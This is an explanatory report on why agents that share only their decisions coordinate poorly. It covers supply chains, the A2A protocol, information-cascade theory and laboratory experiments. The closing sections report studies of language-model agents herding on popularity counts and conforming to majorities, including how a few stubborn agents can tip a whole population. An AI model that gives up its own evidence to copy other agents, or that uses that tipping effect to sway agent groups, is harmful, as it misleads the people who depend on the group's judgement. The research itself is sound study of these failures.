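# How groups of capable agents fail when they share only their decisions

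## What agents can and cannot learn from each other's decisions

People, companies and computer programs often have to coordinate while seeing little of each other beyond their decisions. For example, a supplier receives an order for 120 units from a retailer that normally orders 100. The larger order may reflect a passing spike in sales or a lasting rise, and the supplier must plan production before finding out which. Economists, management researchers and computer scientists have studied these problems for decades, mostly in people and firms. They now also arise among AI systems that place orders, divide up work and answer questions for one another.

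A supplier that sees only a retailer's order for 120 units cannot tell whether the retailer will keep ordering that many. Suppose the retailer orders what it expects to sell next week, plus whatever brings its stock back to 50 units. If a one-off sale has taken 20 units off the shelf and the retailer expects to sell 100 next week, it orders 120. If the shelf holds its usual 50 units but a new customer has promised to buy 20 a week, raising expected sales from 100 to 120, it also orders 120. The following week it will order 100 in the first case and 120 in the second. A supplier that fixes its production four weeks at a time and guesses wrong will end up with 80 units too many or 80 too few, even if both firms reasoned well.

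In this report, an agent is anything that makes decisions toward a goal, whether a person, a firm or a program. A language-model agent is a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that makes decisions or takes actions in repeated steps toward a goal. A private signal is evidence that only one agent has, such as the retailer's knowledge of its new customer. A decision is locally rational if it is sensible given what the agent knows and has to achieve, whatever the effect on the group. In decision-only sharing, agents see each other's final choices but none of the information or reasoning behind them. The retailer and the supplier are in this position as long as the order form has room only for a quantity.

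### What an agent might reveal

The retailer could put more on the form. The table runs roughly from the least it could disclose to the most.

| What the retailer reveals | Example | What the supplier can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Its decision | "120 units" | The retailer is in one of the situations that lead it to order 120. |
| Its confidence | "120 units, but I am only 60% sure that is right" | The retailer may well change its mind, for reasons the supplier cannot see. |
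| Its reasons in words | "120 units, because stock is low" | The supplier knows what the retailer says it considered, and has to trust that the account is true and complete. |
| Its evidence | Sales records, stock level, the new customer's contract | The supplier can make its own forecast and check the retailer's. |
| Its response rule | "Expected sales, plus whatever brings stock back to 50" | The supplier can predict what the retailer would order in situations that have not yet arisen. |

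The retailer's decision is *d* = *r*(*x*), where *x* is its situation, meaning everything that bears on its choice, including private signals, and *r* is its response rule, which maps every possible situation to a decision. A supplier that sees *d* and knows *r* can rule out every *x* that would have produced a different order. If no two situations produced the same order, the supplier could infer the retailer's exact situation, and sharing only decisions would lose nothing. In the example, two situations produce the same order of 120, so the supplier cannot tell which one occurred. A supplier that does not know *r* learns even less, because it cannot tell which situations an order of 120 rules out.

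The ranking is only rough, because evidence and response rules are useful for different questions. The supplier cannot tell from the retailer's rule whether the spike will pass, because the rule yields 120 either way. It could find out from the new customer's contract. But to predict what the retailer would do after a price rise or during a shortage, the supplier needs the response rule, and the sales records are of limited help.

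The two can also overlap. When a retailer announces what it will order next week if nothing else happens, it states one small part of its rule, and whether it says "100" or "120" also reveals which version of events is true. Partial statements like this matter in practice because few agents could write out their whole response rule. A firm's buyer has never had to think through most of the possible conditions, and a language model has no written rule to share.

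### The claim and the conditions it needs

Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ripple Effect Protocol* that coordination among language-model agents "becomes brittle" when they share their final decisions but not the "reasoning flexibility" that produced them. By their account, locally rational choices then lead to collective failure because agents cannot see each other's reasoning or constraints. "Flexibility" means how an agent's decision would change if stated conditions changed, and their proposed protocol has agents send that information with each decision.

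When they state the claim, they cite three older works in support: experiments on coordination games by Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1990), an analysis of supply chains by Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), and a survey of multi-agent systems by Stone and Veloso (2000). All three predate language-model agents by many years, so the claim extends earlier findings to a new kind of agent. Whether the findings hold for these agents has to be tested empirically.

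It also has a weaker and a stronger reading. The weaker reading is that agents need to share more than their decisions to coordinate. The stronger one is that sharing their reasons as well is still not enough, and that they also need to know about each other's flexibility. Chopra and colleagues hold the stronger view, and the agents in their comparison group did exchange free-form reasons. In their example, a retailer explains an unusually large order by saying that inventory is low after a local demand spike, but firms further up the supply chain still cannot tell whether this is a temporary fluctuation or a longer-term shift.

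This illustration seems less decisive than it looks, because the retailer gave a poor reason. "A one-off sale emptied part of the shelf" would have answered the supplier's question. Chopra and colleagues' improved message has three parts: order 15 more units if demand rises by 10%, order 5 fewer if upstream capacity improves, and the current spike seems temporary. The first two are sensitivities, meaning they state how a decision would change. The third, which answers the supplier's question, is an ordinary judgement about the evidence.

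On either reading, sharing decisions alone does damage only under certain conditions. The first is that the agents' decisions must affect one another. They may do so directly, as when the supplier's sales depend on the retailer's orders, or through inference, when one agent treats another's choice as evidence about the world. Such inference can produce an information cascade, in which agents choose the same option regardless of their private signals.

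The choices must also be too coarse to reveal the evidence behind them. Chopra and colleagues do not discuss this condition, but the claim needs it, because agents whose choices fully revealed their circumstances would have nothing left to share. A yes-or-no choice is obviously coarse, but an order quantity can be too coarse as well. The order for 120 combined the retailer's expected sales and its missing stock into one number, so it did not reveal either one.

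Delay makes a wrong guess more harmful. If the supplier could revise its plan every week, a wrong guess would put it off by 20 units instead of 80 before the retailer's next order revealed the mistake. Delay does more harm in a longer chain, where each firm's wrong guess also affects the orders it places with its own suppliers. This is partly responsible for the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more at each stage up the supply chain. When agents cannot revise their choices, as in the simplest models of cascades, feedback comes too late to help the agent that made the choice.

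### Why AI agents often see only each other's outputs

Companies that want their AI agents to work with other companies' agents need a common message format. One widely backed candidate is the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A. Google published it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, and its developers froze version 1.0 on March 12, 2026. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes "opaque execution" among its guiding principles, meaning that agents work together using their declared capabilities and the information they exchange, "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations".

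According to Ghumare, an agent that delegates work to another gets a card listing the other agent's abilities, an identifier for the task, and the states the task passes through. It does not get the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. A task can end as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. An agent that receives "rejected" with no explanation cannot tell whether the other agent is busy for the next hour or will never accept that kind of work.

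The principle allows agents to be opaque but doesn't require it. A2A messages can carry text, files and structured data, and developers can define extensions with extra fields. Two agents could therefore exchange evidence or even response rules, but their builders would have to agree on how to express them. Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, written by an engineer at the cloud data company Eon, shows what this involves. Eon's assistant passes questions to specialist agents, about twenty of which run inside a single service. Three kinds of specialist had to run outside it: one that holds sensitive credentials, one that follows its own release schedule, and customers' own agents, whose source code Eon will never see.

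When questions crossed that boundary, the answers came back as text without the basis for them. The team wrote an extension to carry the underlying query, the freshness of the data and a measure of confidence. In terms of the table above, they added confidence and some of the evidence, but nothing like a response rule. This is one team's experience with the older version 0.3, although the extension mechanism works the same way in version 1.0.

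It is unclear how many agents communicate through A2A today. *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) reports that more than 150 organizations back the protocol and that it is in production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms actually use it. The protocol is therefore better evidence of how its designers expect agents from different companies to interact than of how most agents communicate now.

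*Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, the project's own introduction, presents opacity between agents partly as a way to protect intellectual property. AI developers have a similar motive for keeping their models' reasoning private. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the model's full written reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Other agents may therefore be unable to obtain such a model's full reasoning, even if the company whose agent uses the model would be happy to share it.

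How much agents can share also depends on who owns them. Agents owned by a single company can share memory and instructions, and Chopra and colleagues accept that such centrally organised systems work well within one organisation. They are concerned with open networks, where different organisations build and own the agents. There, an agent's response rule can be commercially sensitive. For example, if a retailer tells its supplier how much it would still order after a price rise, the supplier learns how far it can raise the price.

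### Conflict of interest and incompetence

Groups of agents also fail for reasons that have little to do with what they share. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate. It lists unequal information as a risk factor that can lead to either. The failure that comes from sharing only decisions is closest to miscoordination. The retailer and the supplier may disagree over price, but both are better off if the supplier makes the right number of units.

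One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that every agent knew everything the others knew. The supplier's problem would disappear, but a conflict of interest would remain. Fishing companies that share one stock of fish can each gain by sending out another boat, even if they all know exactly how many fish are left and what the others plan to do. One of the tests by Chopra and colleagues is a simulated fishery of this type, and better information alone could not fully explain an improvement there. Something would also have to make the companies more willing to hold back, such as an offer to fish less if the others do the same.

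Hammond and colleagues mention in a footnote that some multi-agent risks come mainly from agents' general incompetencies or vulnerabilities, whatever their objectives. To test whether incompetence is causing a failure, one can imagine replacing each agent with a much better reasoner that has the same information and goal. In the supplier's place, such a reasoner could do somewhat better. It could study past orders to learn how often spikes pass, or hedge by making 110 units a week, which would cut the worst error over four weeks from 80 units to 40. But however well it reasoned, it could not tell from an order of 120 units whether this spike would pass.

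Real failures often combine missing information with limited competence. Chopra and colleagues describe language-model agents that hand a task back and forth indefinitely, each waiting for the other to confirm. Each agent lacks information about the other's state, but a competent agent would notice the repetition after a few rounds and break the loop. An experimenter can separate the two causes by giving a stronger model the same information, and then giving the original model more information.

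## Information cascades: how choices stop revealing evidence

Groups can also fail when every agent reasons perfectly and none gains from another's mistake. The best-studied example is the information cascade. Economists first modelled it in 1992, when Abhijit Banerjee published one model and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch independently published another in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In both models, a group can settle on the worse option even though its members together hold more than enough evidence to find the better one.

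### The model

Suppose each retailer in a line must choose between two suppliers, A and B. Only one is reliable, and at the start each is equally likely to be the reliable one. Every retailer places a small trial order, and the result is its private signal. The signal points to the reliable supplier with probability *p*, which is above one half, and the signals are independent given which supplier is reliable.

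The retailers then choose one at a time in a fixed order. Each sees what all the earlier retailers chose but not their trial results, and nobody finds out how the earlier choices turned out. A retailer gains if it picks the reliable supplier, whatever the others do. All of them know these facts and how the others reason.

In this model, a retailer whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own trial result. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of three decades of research, uses the same tie-breaking rule. In the 1992 paper, an agent in this position tosses a coin instead. The numbers differ under that rule, but the argument still holds.

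### Why a lead of two choices ends the learning

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to apply here in terms of odds. The odds that A is reliable start at 1 to 1. Each signal for A multiplies them by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each signal for B divides them by the same amount. After *a* signals for A and *b* signals for B, the odds are therefore

(*p*/(1 − *p*))^(*a* − *b*) to 1.

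Only the difference between the two counts matters. If *p* is 0.7, each signal changes the odds by a factor of 7/3, so a lead of one signal makes A 70% likely to be reliable and a lead of two makes it 84% likely.

Retailer 1 has only its own trial result and follows it, so anyone who sees its choice can infer the result. Suppose it chooses A. Retailer 2 then knows that retailer 1's result favoured A. If retailer 2's own result also favours A, it chooses A. If its own result favours B, the evidence is balanced, and it chooses B by the rule for ties. Retailer 2's choice therefore reveals its result too.

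If retailers 1 and 2 have both chosen A, retailer 3 can infer two signals for A. A third signal for A would make A 93% likely to be reliable, and a signal for B would cancel one of the two and leave A at 70%. Retailer 3 therefore chooses A whatever its trial showed, so the others learn nothing from its choice. Retailer 4 can infer only the same two signals, so it also chooses A whatever its trial showed, as does every later retailer in this information cascade.

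If retailers 1 and 2 choose differently, their signals cancel out, and retailer 3 is in the same position as retailer 1. Learning continues until one supplier is two choices ahead.

As with the order for 120 units, knowing retailer 3's response rule does not reveal its trial result, because the rule gives the same decision for either result. Retailer 3 would have to report the result or, less directly, state how much contrary evidence would change its mind.

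But retailer 3 has no incentive to reveal its trial result. If the trial favoured B, choosing B would give it a 30% chance of being right, against 70% for A. Choosing B would help later retailers by showing them what the trial found, but retailer 3 would have to accept the lower chance of being right. Economists call this effect on what others can learn an information externality, because the agent making the decision neither gains nor loses from it.

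### How often a cascade is wrong

With *p* = 0.7, retailers 1 and 2 both get correct signals with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both get wrong ones with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The remaining 42% of the time their signals conflict, and the next pair starts afresh with the same chances. The probability that the eventual cascade is wrong is therefore

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 15.5%.

Each pair of retailers has a 58% chance of starting a cascade, so on average about 3.4 retailers (1.7 pairs) choose on their own evidence, and everyone after them copies. The chance that ten retailers choose without starting a cascade is only about 1.3%.

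Making the line longer does not help. The millionth retailer still has a 15.5% chance of being wrong, compared with 30% if it decided alone, because almost none of the retailers before it added any evidence. If 101 retailers compared their trial results and went with the majority, they would be wrong about once in 75,000 tries. Even five retailers who compared results would be wrong only 16.3% of the time, nearly matching the millionth retailer in a line where each sees only the earlier choices.

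The same calculation for weaker and stronger signals gives these chances of choosing the wrong option:

| Accuracy of each signal | One agent alone | An agent late in the line | 101 agents who pool their signals | Average number of agents who choose on their own evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 40% | 16% | 4.0 |
| 70% | 30% | 15.5% | 0.001% | 3.4 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.2% | practically 0% | 2.4 |

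When signals are weak, agents late in the line do hardly better than they would alone. Pooling all the agents' signals would help them a great deal, but by the time a cascade starts, only about four agents have revealed anything about their signals.

The outcome also depends on the order of the evidence. If the first four trial results are A, A, B, B, every retailer chooses A. The same results in the order B, B, A, A lead every retailer to choose B, although overall they favour neither supplier.

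Breaking ties with a coin toss, as in the 1992 paper, raises the chance of a wrong cascade at *p* = 0.7 from 15.5% to about 25%. The toss makes retailer 2's choice a less reliable guide to its signal, so the cascade starts from weaker evidence.

In their review, Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a more general limit, which they call the Two-Signal Principle. If private signals have a maximum strength, all the earlier choices together never reveal more evidence than two signals of that strength would. Once the choices reveal more than one such signal, the next agent ignores its own evidence, and later choices add no evidence.

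### Better-informed agents can make the group worse off

Suppose retailer 1's trial is accurate 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. Retailer 2 will now copy retailer 1 even when its own trial disagrees, because retailer 1's evidence is slightly stronger, and every later retailer will do the same. They are all wrong whenever retailer 1 is, which is 29% of the time, almost twice as often as when all the trials were equally accurate. This follows from a result by Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992), who conclude that it can be better if the best-informed agents choose last.

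According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in order from most junior to most senior. Bikhchandani and colleagues report in their review that some present-day courts, including those of the US Navy, have similar rules.

If agents can choose when to act, those with the best evidence may well go first, because they have the least to gain from waiting to see what others do. The review describes a model in which everyone waits until the best-informed agent moves, and then all the others copy it at once, so the group's choice rests on a single signal.

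### Stronger signals and finer choices

The retailers stop learning because no trial result can outweigh a lead of two. Suppose a retailer occasionally gets much stronger evidence, such as an audit that shows with 99.9% confidence which supplier is reliable. A retailer with an audit against the popular supplier would choose the other one, and later retailers could infer that it had a good reason. Nobody would be in a cascade until the earlier choices were more convincing than an audit, so a cascade would be wrong at most about 0.1% of the time.

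Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, call signals unbounded if, for any level of certainty short of 100%, an agent has some chance of receiving a signal strong enough to justify it. With two possible states of the world and two options, agents are sure to settle on the right option eventually if signals are unbounded, but can settle on the wrong one if signals are bounded. With more than two possible states, whether agents learn also depends on their preferences, as *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* explains.

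Eventual learning may be of little use to a group that has to decide this year. If very strong signals are rare, agents can spend a long time choosing the wrong option before one turns up. Bikhchandani and colleagues also point out in their review that no data could distinguish extremely strong but extremely rare signals from signals that never occur.

Smith and Sørensen also showed, in a 1996 version of their paper, that agents can all end up choosing the same option without ever being in a cascade. Each would still follow a strong enough contrary signal, but none happens to receive one. Herding, any tendency to choose what others have chosen, is therefore broader than a cascade. A researcher who sees only a hundred identical choices cannot tell whether the agents were ignoring their evidence.

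Finer choices can also keep agents learning. Suppose each retailer can divide its business between A and B in any proportion, and its loss grows with the square of the share it gives the unreliable supplier. Its best policy is to give A a share equal to the probability that A is reliable. Retailer 1, with a signal for A, gives A 70%. If retailer 2 also has a signal for A, it gives A 84%, and with a signal for B it gives A 50%. Each share reveals exactly what the retailer believes, so later retailers can infer every signal. Lee (1993), in *On the convergence of informational cascades*, showed that agents with a continuous range of choices generally converge on the right one, while a finite set of choices allows wrong cascades.

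Choices from a continuous range reveal each retailer's signal only if the best choice shifts with every small change in belief. If the loss were proportional to the distance from the ideal, each retailer would give all its business to whichever supplier looked better, and the extra options would reveal nothing. A cap has a similar effect. If no retailer may give A more than 75% of its business, then once earlier choices reveal three signals for A, the next retailer gives A 75% whatever its own signal.

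In Banerjee's model, an extreme case, agents choose any point on a line, but only one point earns a reward. Some agents have no signal, and those who have one cannot tell whether it reveals the right point or is pure noise. Because a near miss earns nothing, agents have no reason to move partway from an earlier choice toward their own evidence. They either copy the earlier choice exactly or ignore it, so the group can settle on a wrong point even with infinitely many to choose from.

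Adding options does not always help. According to the review, an attractive middle option can start a cascade sooner if agents settle on it instead of acting on their own signals. People may also limit their own options. There is evidence that investors tend to place orders in round numbers, so their orders reveal less than they could.

Differences in taste can help a group learn from its members' choices, but they can also prevent it from learning. In *Social learning with private and common values*, Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers gave each agent a private preference in addition to the shared question of which option is better. Under weak conditions, the choices of a large enough group then always reveal the answer. A plausible reason is that there are always some agents whose tastes leave them nearly indifferent, so their signals decide their choices. But Smith and Sørensen found that groups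 with differing preferences can also get stuck in a state called confounded learning. Each type of agent continues to split between the two options, and nobody can learn the answer conclusively from past choices because each choice might reflect either evidence or taste.

### How a little public evidence breaks a cascade

Suppose a million retailers have chosen A, all because of the first two. A trade magazine then publishes one more trial result, no more accurate than the retailers' own, which favours B. The public evidence now favours A by one signal. The next retailer will choose B if its own trial favoured B, so its choice again reveals its trial result. The million earlier choices don't prevent this, because every retailer knows that nearly all of them were copies.

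In the 1992 model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, public evidence slightly weaker than one agent's signal is enough to break a cascade, because agents cannot be sure that the second adopter had a favourable signal. It may have tossed a coin. Other causes of uniform behaviour, such as penalties for deviating or a wish to fit in, tend to get stronger as more people conform, but a cascade with a million followers is as easy to break as one with ten.

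They also calculated how much occasional public evidence would help. When private signals are right 75% of the time and there is no public evidence, the 1,000th person in line is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% with an average of one public signal per thousand people, each as accurate as a private one, and to 98% with ten. If public signals keep arriving, the group is certain to reach the right option eventually.

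Public evidence released after a cascade has begun can only help, because agents have already stopped learning from one another's choices. But weak public evidence released before anyone has chosen can leave some agents worse off. It can push early agents toward one option, so that their choices reveal less about their own signals, and later agents can lose more from this than they gain from the evidence.

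### How people behave in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model with people in 1997. In groups of six, participants took turns guessing which of two equally likely possibilities was true. Each participant saw the earlier guesses and a private signal that was right two times in three. *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, 2007) reports that a cascade formed and lasted to the end in 64% of Anderson and Holt's 45 sequences, and formed but later broke in another 27%. Participants whose signals contradicted the cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time.

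A cascade has little time to break in only six guesses, so Goeree and colleagues used lines of 20 and 40 people, mostly students at Caltech and UCLA. A die roll picked one of two urns, each holding nine balls, some red and some blue. Each participant privately saw the colour of one ball and then guessed the urn, knowing all earlier guesses. A correct guess paid $1 and a wrong one 10 cents. The urn's main colour made up five of the nine balls in some sessions and six in others, so the ball a participant saw pointed to the right urn 56% or 67% of the time.

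The researchers counted a cascade whenever one urn was two informative guesses ahead, the point at which a perfect reasoner would ignore its own ball. All 322 sequences contained at least one cascade. In theory, practically every sequence should have ended in an unbroken cascade, but the first cascade lasted to the end in only 17 of the 206 sequences with 20 people and 8 of the 116 with 40. Cascades typically broke after a few guesses and then formed again. The 40-person sequences with the weaker signals had seven or eight cascades per sequence.

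Of the people who broke a cascade, 84% had a signal that contradicted it, so these breaks carried information that helped groups correct themselves. After a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right about 21% of the time, while after a correct cascade broke, the next one was wrong less than 6% of the time. Correction was still slow, because most wrong cascades that broke formed again on the same wrong urn.

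To explain the pattern, Goeree and colleagues replaced perfect reasoners with agents who sometimes make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lower their expected payoff more. Going against a cascade lowers the expected payoff less for agents whose own signal also goes against it, so they do it more often. A break is therefore always some evidence of a contrary signal, and agents who understand this eventually learn the truth.

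More specifically, people may give too much weight to their own evidence. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled data from 13 cascade experiments. A perfect reasoner abandons its own signal as soon as the signal is more likely to be wrong than right. The average participant did so only when the odds against the signal were above 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, most participants failed to do it. In an earlier version of the paper, their earnings in those situations were 53% of what was possible, little better than choosing at random.

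Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found a flaw in this analysis. Weizsäcker had estimated from the data how often signals were right, although the experimenters had told participants the true figure. In a small sample the estimate can differ from the true figure, so someone who reasoned correctly from the figure they were given could appear mistaken. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues redid the analysis with the true values, using 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, most of them from the same experiments.

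| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How often people followed others when that was the better choice | 44% | 60% |
| Chance of their own signal being wrong at which people were as likely to drop it as to keep it | 68% | 61% |

After the correction, the bias remained, but it was smaller and cost people less money. They earned 87% of what they could have in cases where they should have followed others, and 93% in cases where they should have followed their own signal. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also cite their own experiment, with almost 20,000 observations, in which the bias nearly disappeared. People in these experiments seem to follow others somewhat too little, by an amount that varies with the setting.

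A bias of this size would partly explain when cascades last. In theory, someone who faces a lead of two and has a contrary signal should put the odds against that signal at *p*/(1 − *p*) to 1, where *p* is the probability that a signal is right. When signals are right 56% of the time, the odds are 1.25 to 1, too low to persuade the average participant on either estimate. In lines of 20 with signals of that accuracy, Goeree and colleagues saw unbroken cascades in 5 of 116 sequences. With signals right 67% of the time, the odds are 2 to 1, and 12 of 90 cascades went unbroken. In one extra session with signals right 75% of the time, the odds were 3 to 1, and 28 of 30 lasted. The fit is only rough, because participants make mistakes and their choices are weaker evidence than the theory assumes.

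When people give too much weight to their own signals, they lose a little money, but their choices reveal evidence to everyone who chooses after them. This reluctance to copy others can hurt when some people know more. In a laboratory experiment on networks, Agranov and Gillen found that participants copied better-informed neighbours too little, and that groups did better when the most central members had no private signals.

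People also err in the other direction, by counting copied choices as independent evidence. In *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019), participants late in the line guessed less accurately when people could see more of the earlier guesses. Perfect reasoners would have accounted for many of those guesses being responses to the same few early ones. The results fit a simpler model in which people overlook this, which gives the first few guesses too much influence, especially when more guesses are visible.

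Copying can help when everyone has access to the same evidence. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2022) gave all participants access to the same public data and let some groups also see their members' choices. Those groups picked the best option more often, even though the choices added no information beyond the data. Copying could not hide evidence in this experiment because no one had any that the others lacked.

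## Herding in populations of language-model agents

In cascade experiments, people slightly favor their own evidence, which helps break wrong cascades. Groups of language-model agents may lack this protection. If the agents are copies of a single model, they would all share any excessive tendency to defer to earlier choices.

### A music market for model agents

The most detailed test adapts Music Lab, an experiment that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. They divided participants among separate "worlds", each an online market where people could sample and download the same 48 unfamiliar songs. In most worlds, participants could see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song, while in the others they saw no counts. Visible counts made songs' success more unequal and harder to predict, especially when songs appeared in order of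 popularity.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted the design for 13 models and 168,480 agents. They generated 48 new songs, so that the songs were unlikely to be in any model's training data, and presented only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and favourite genres. It saw all 48 titles, chose four songs to read, and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent's turn.

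Each model had 17 worlds, and every recommendation count started at zero. In one independent world, 1,440 agents saw no counts. In eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw the counts beside titles listed in random order. In eight strong-influence worlds of the same size, they saw the counts beside titles sorted from most to least recommended.

Agents in the influence worlds saw the counts both when choosing what to read and when deciding what to recommend. They might therefore never open a song with a low count, and then none of them would find out how good its lyrics are, a problem the cascade model leaves out.

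### Measuring divergence and unpredictability

Let *p*(*i*, *w*) be song *i*'s share of all recommendations in world *w*, and *q*(*i*) its share in the independent world. The divergence of world *w* from independent judgment is

*D*(*w*) = Σ *p*(*i*, *w*) × log(*p*(*i*, *w*) / *q*(*i*)), summed over all 48 songs.

This quantity, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they become more different. Hashemi and colleagues first added half a recommendation to every song's count, because a song with an independent share of zero could otherwise make the result infinite. They then averaged the divergence over the eight worlds of each kind.

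Unpredictability, *U*, is the average gap between a song's shares in two worlds of the same kind:

*U* = the mean of |*p*(*i*, *j*) − *p*(*i*, *k*)| over all 48 songs *i* and all 28 pairs of worlds *j* and *k*.

Suppose a market has only two songs, and agents who see no counts split evenly between them. If song A wins 90% of recommendations in each of two influence worlds, the divergence is 0.37 in both (using natural logarithms) and unpredictability is zero. If A wins 90% in one world and B wins 90% in the other, the divergence is still 0.37 in both, but unpredictability is 0.8. The counts move agents equally far from their independent judgment in both cases, but the winner depends on chance only in the second.

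### What the models did

When counts were visible, every model's recommendations differed from the ones it made independently. The models' average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. The ratio fell because ranking the list increased people's divergence proportionally more than the models'.

Without counts, the models' collective choices were very repeatable. When Hashemi and colleagues randomly split an independent world into two halves of 720 agents, each song's share was nearly the same in both. With counts, worlds with the same songs and the same model came to favour different songs.

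The five reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, herded less than the eight other models. The other models diverged 2.4 times as far under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence, and their worlds were nearly twice as unpredictable. Under strong influence, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, diverged more than eight times as much.

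Models with higher scores on a general capability index also herded less. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, where it narrowly missed statistical significance. Because the highest scorers were all reasoning models, these results cannot separate the effect of general capability from that of reasoning before answering.

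Early choices had lasting effects. The table gives correlations for two ways to predict a song's popularity, where 1 is a perfect match. The "Independent" columns compare market shares with those in the independent world. The "First 30" columns compare later agents' choices with those of the first 30 agents in the same world.

| Population | Independent, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Independent, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
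|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | above 0.99 |
| Average of reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Average of other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

In the Gemma 3 4B worlds with ranked lists, the first 30 agents' choices largely determined those of the other 690. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest capability score, followed the early agents more closely than its own independent ranking. People did so only when the list was ranked by popularity.

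People also corrected early mistakes more reliably than the models did. In 15 of Music Lab's 16 influence worlds, downloads matched the independent ranking better in the second half of the experiment than in the first. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the models, the correlation rose in some cases and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues note that models might still correct early mistakes in longer sequences. A population that stays close to its independent ranking from the start, as GPT-5's did, also has less to correct.

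### Limits of the music experiment

The comparison with people is rough. Music Lab used different songs, and its participants chose how many to sample and downloaded songs, whereas the models recommended them. Under weak influence, participants saw the songs in a grid, while the models saw a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human results as a qualitative benchmark and call for a matched experiment with people.

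When no counts were visible, people chose songs near the top of a list far more often than most models did. Some of the human herding on ranked lists may therefore come from a habit of starting at the top, so people may respond to popularity itself less than the figures suggest. Correcting for this might make the models look worse by comparison.

The task also has no correct answer. The agents had to choose songs to recommend to others, and a high count is some evidence of what others like, so divergence is not necessarily a mistake. The unpredictability is harder to defend, because worlds with the same songs and similar mixes of personas ended up with different favourites, which cannot all be the songs people like best. Even a careful agent would struggle to interpret the counts, because they combine the choices of agents who judged for themselves with those of agents who followed earlier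 counts.

All the agents in a population used the same model, and they had no incentive to conform or to be accurate. They also had no private signals of known strength, so the experiment can show herding but not whether an information cascade in the strict sense formed. The main patterns persisted when the researchers made the non-reasoning models' outputs less random and when they let agents read 12 songs instead of four, although reading more songs reduced herding. Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to herd less on simple tasks like this one, but caution that harder tasks, incentives and social pressure could increase herding.

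### When the majority outweighs an agent's own preference

The music agents each acted once, but *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied groups whose members could keep changing their opinions. Fifty copies of a model each held one of two opinions, such as "cats" or "dogs". At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of the others' opinions and replied with the opinion it supported. The agents had no memory, even of their own previous opinions.

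Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted almost all the responses. If *m* is the share of agents who support A minus the share who support B, the agent chooses A with probability

½ × (1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number *β* measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures the model's own preference for A. For example, if *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.2, an agent chooses A 69% of the time when the others are evenly split, but only 6% of the time when 95% of them support B. A population that starts with 95% support for B will therefore settle at about 94%, although every member leans toward A.

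A population can get stuck like this only if *β* is above 1 and the preference, *h*, is weak enough. With *β* at 2, *h* must be below about 0.27. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met the condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. In some cases, De Marzo and colleagues could tip a population to the other side by adding stubborn agents equal to less than 10% of its members. The population stayed on the new side after they removed the stubborn agents.

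A little public evidence can break an information cascade, but the agents in these groups had preferences and no new evidence. Each responded to the size of the majority without knowing how it had formed. In tests with 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence stayed the same or increased slightly as groups grew, while the model's own preference tended to weaken. This suggests that larger groups are at least as vulnerable to herding.

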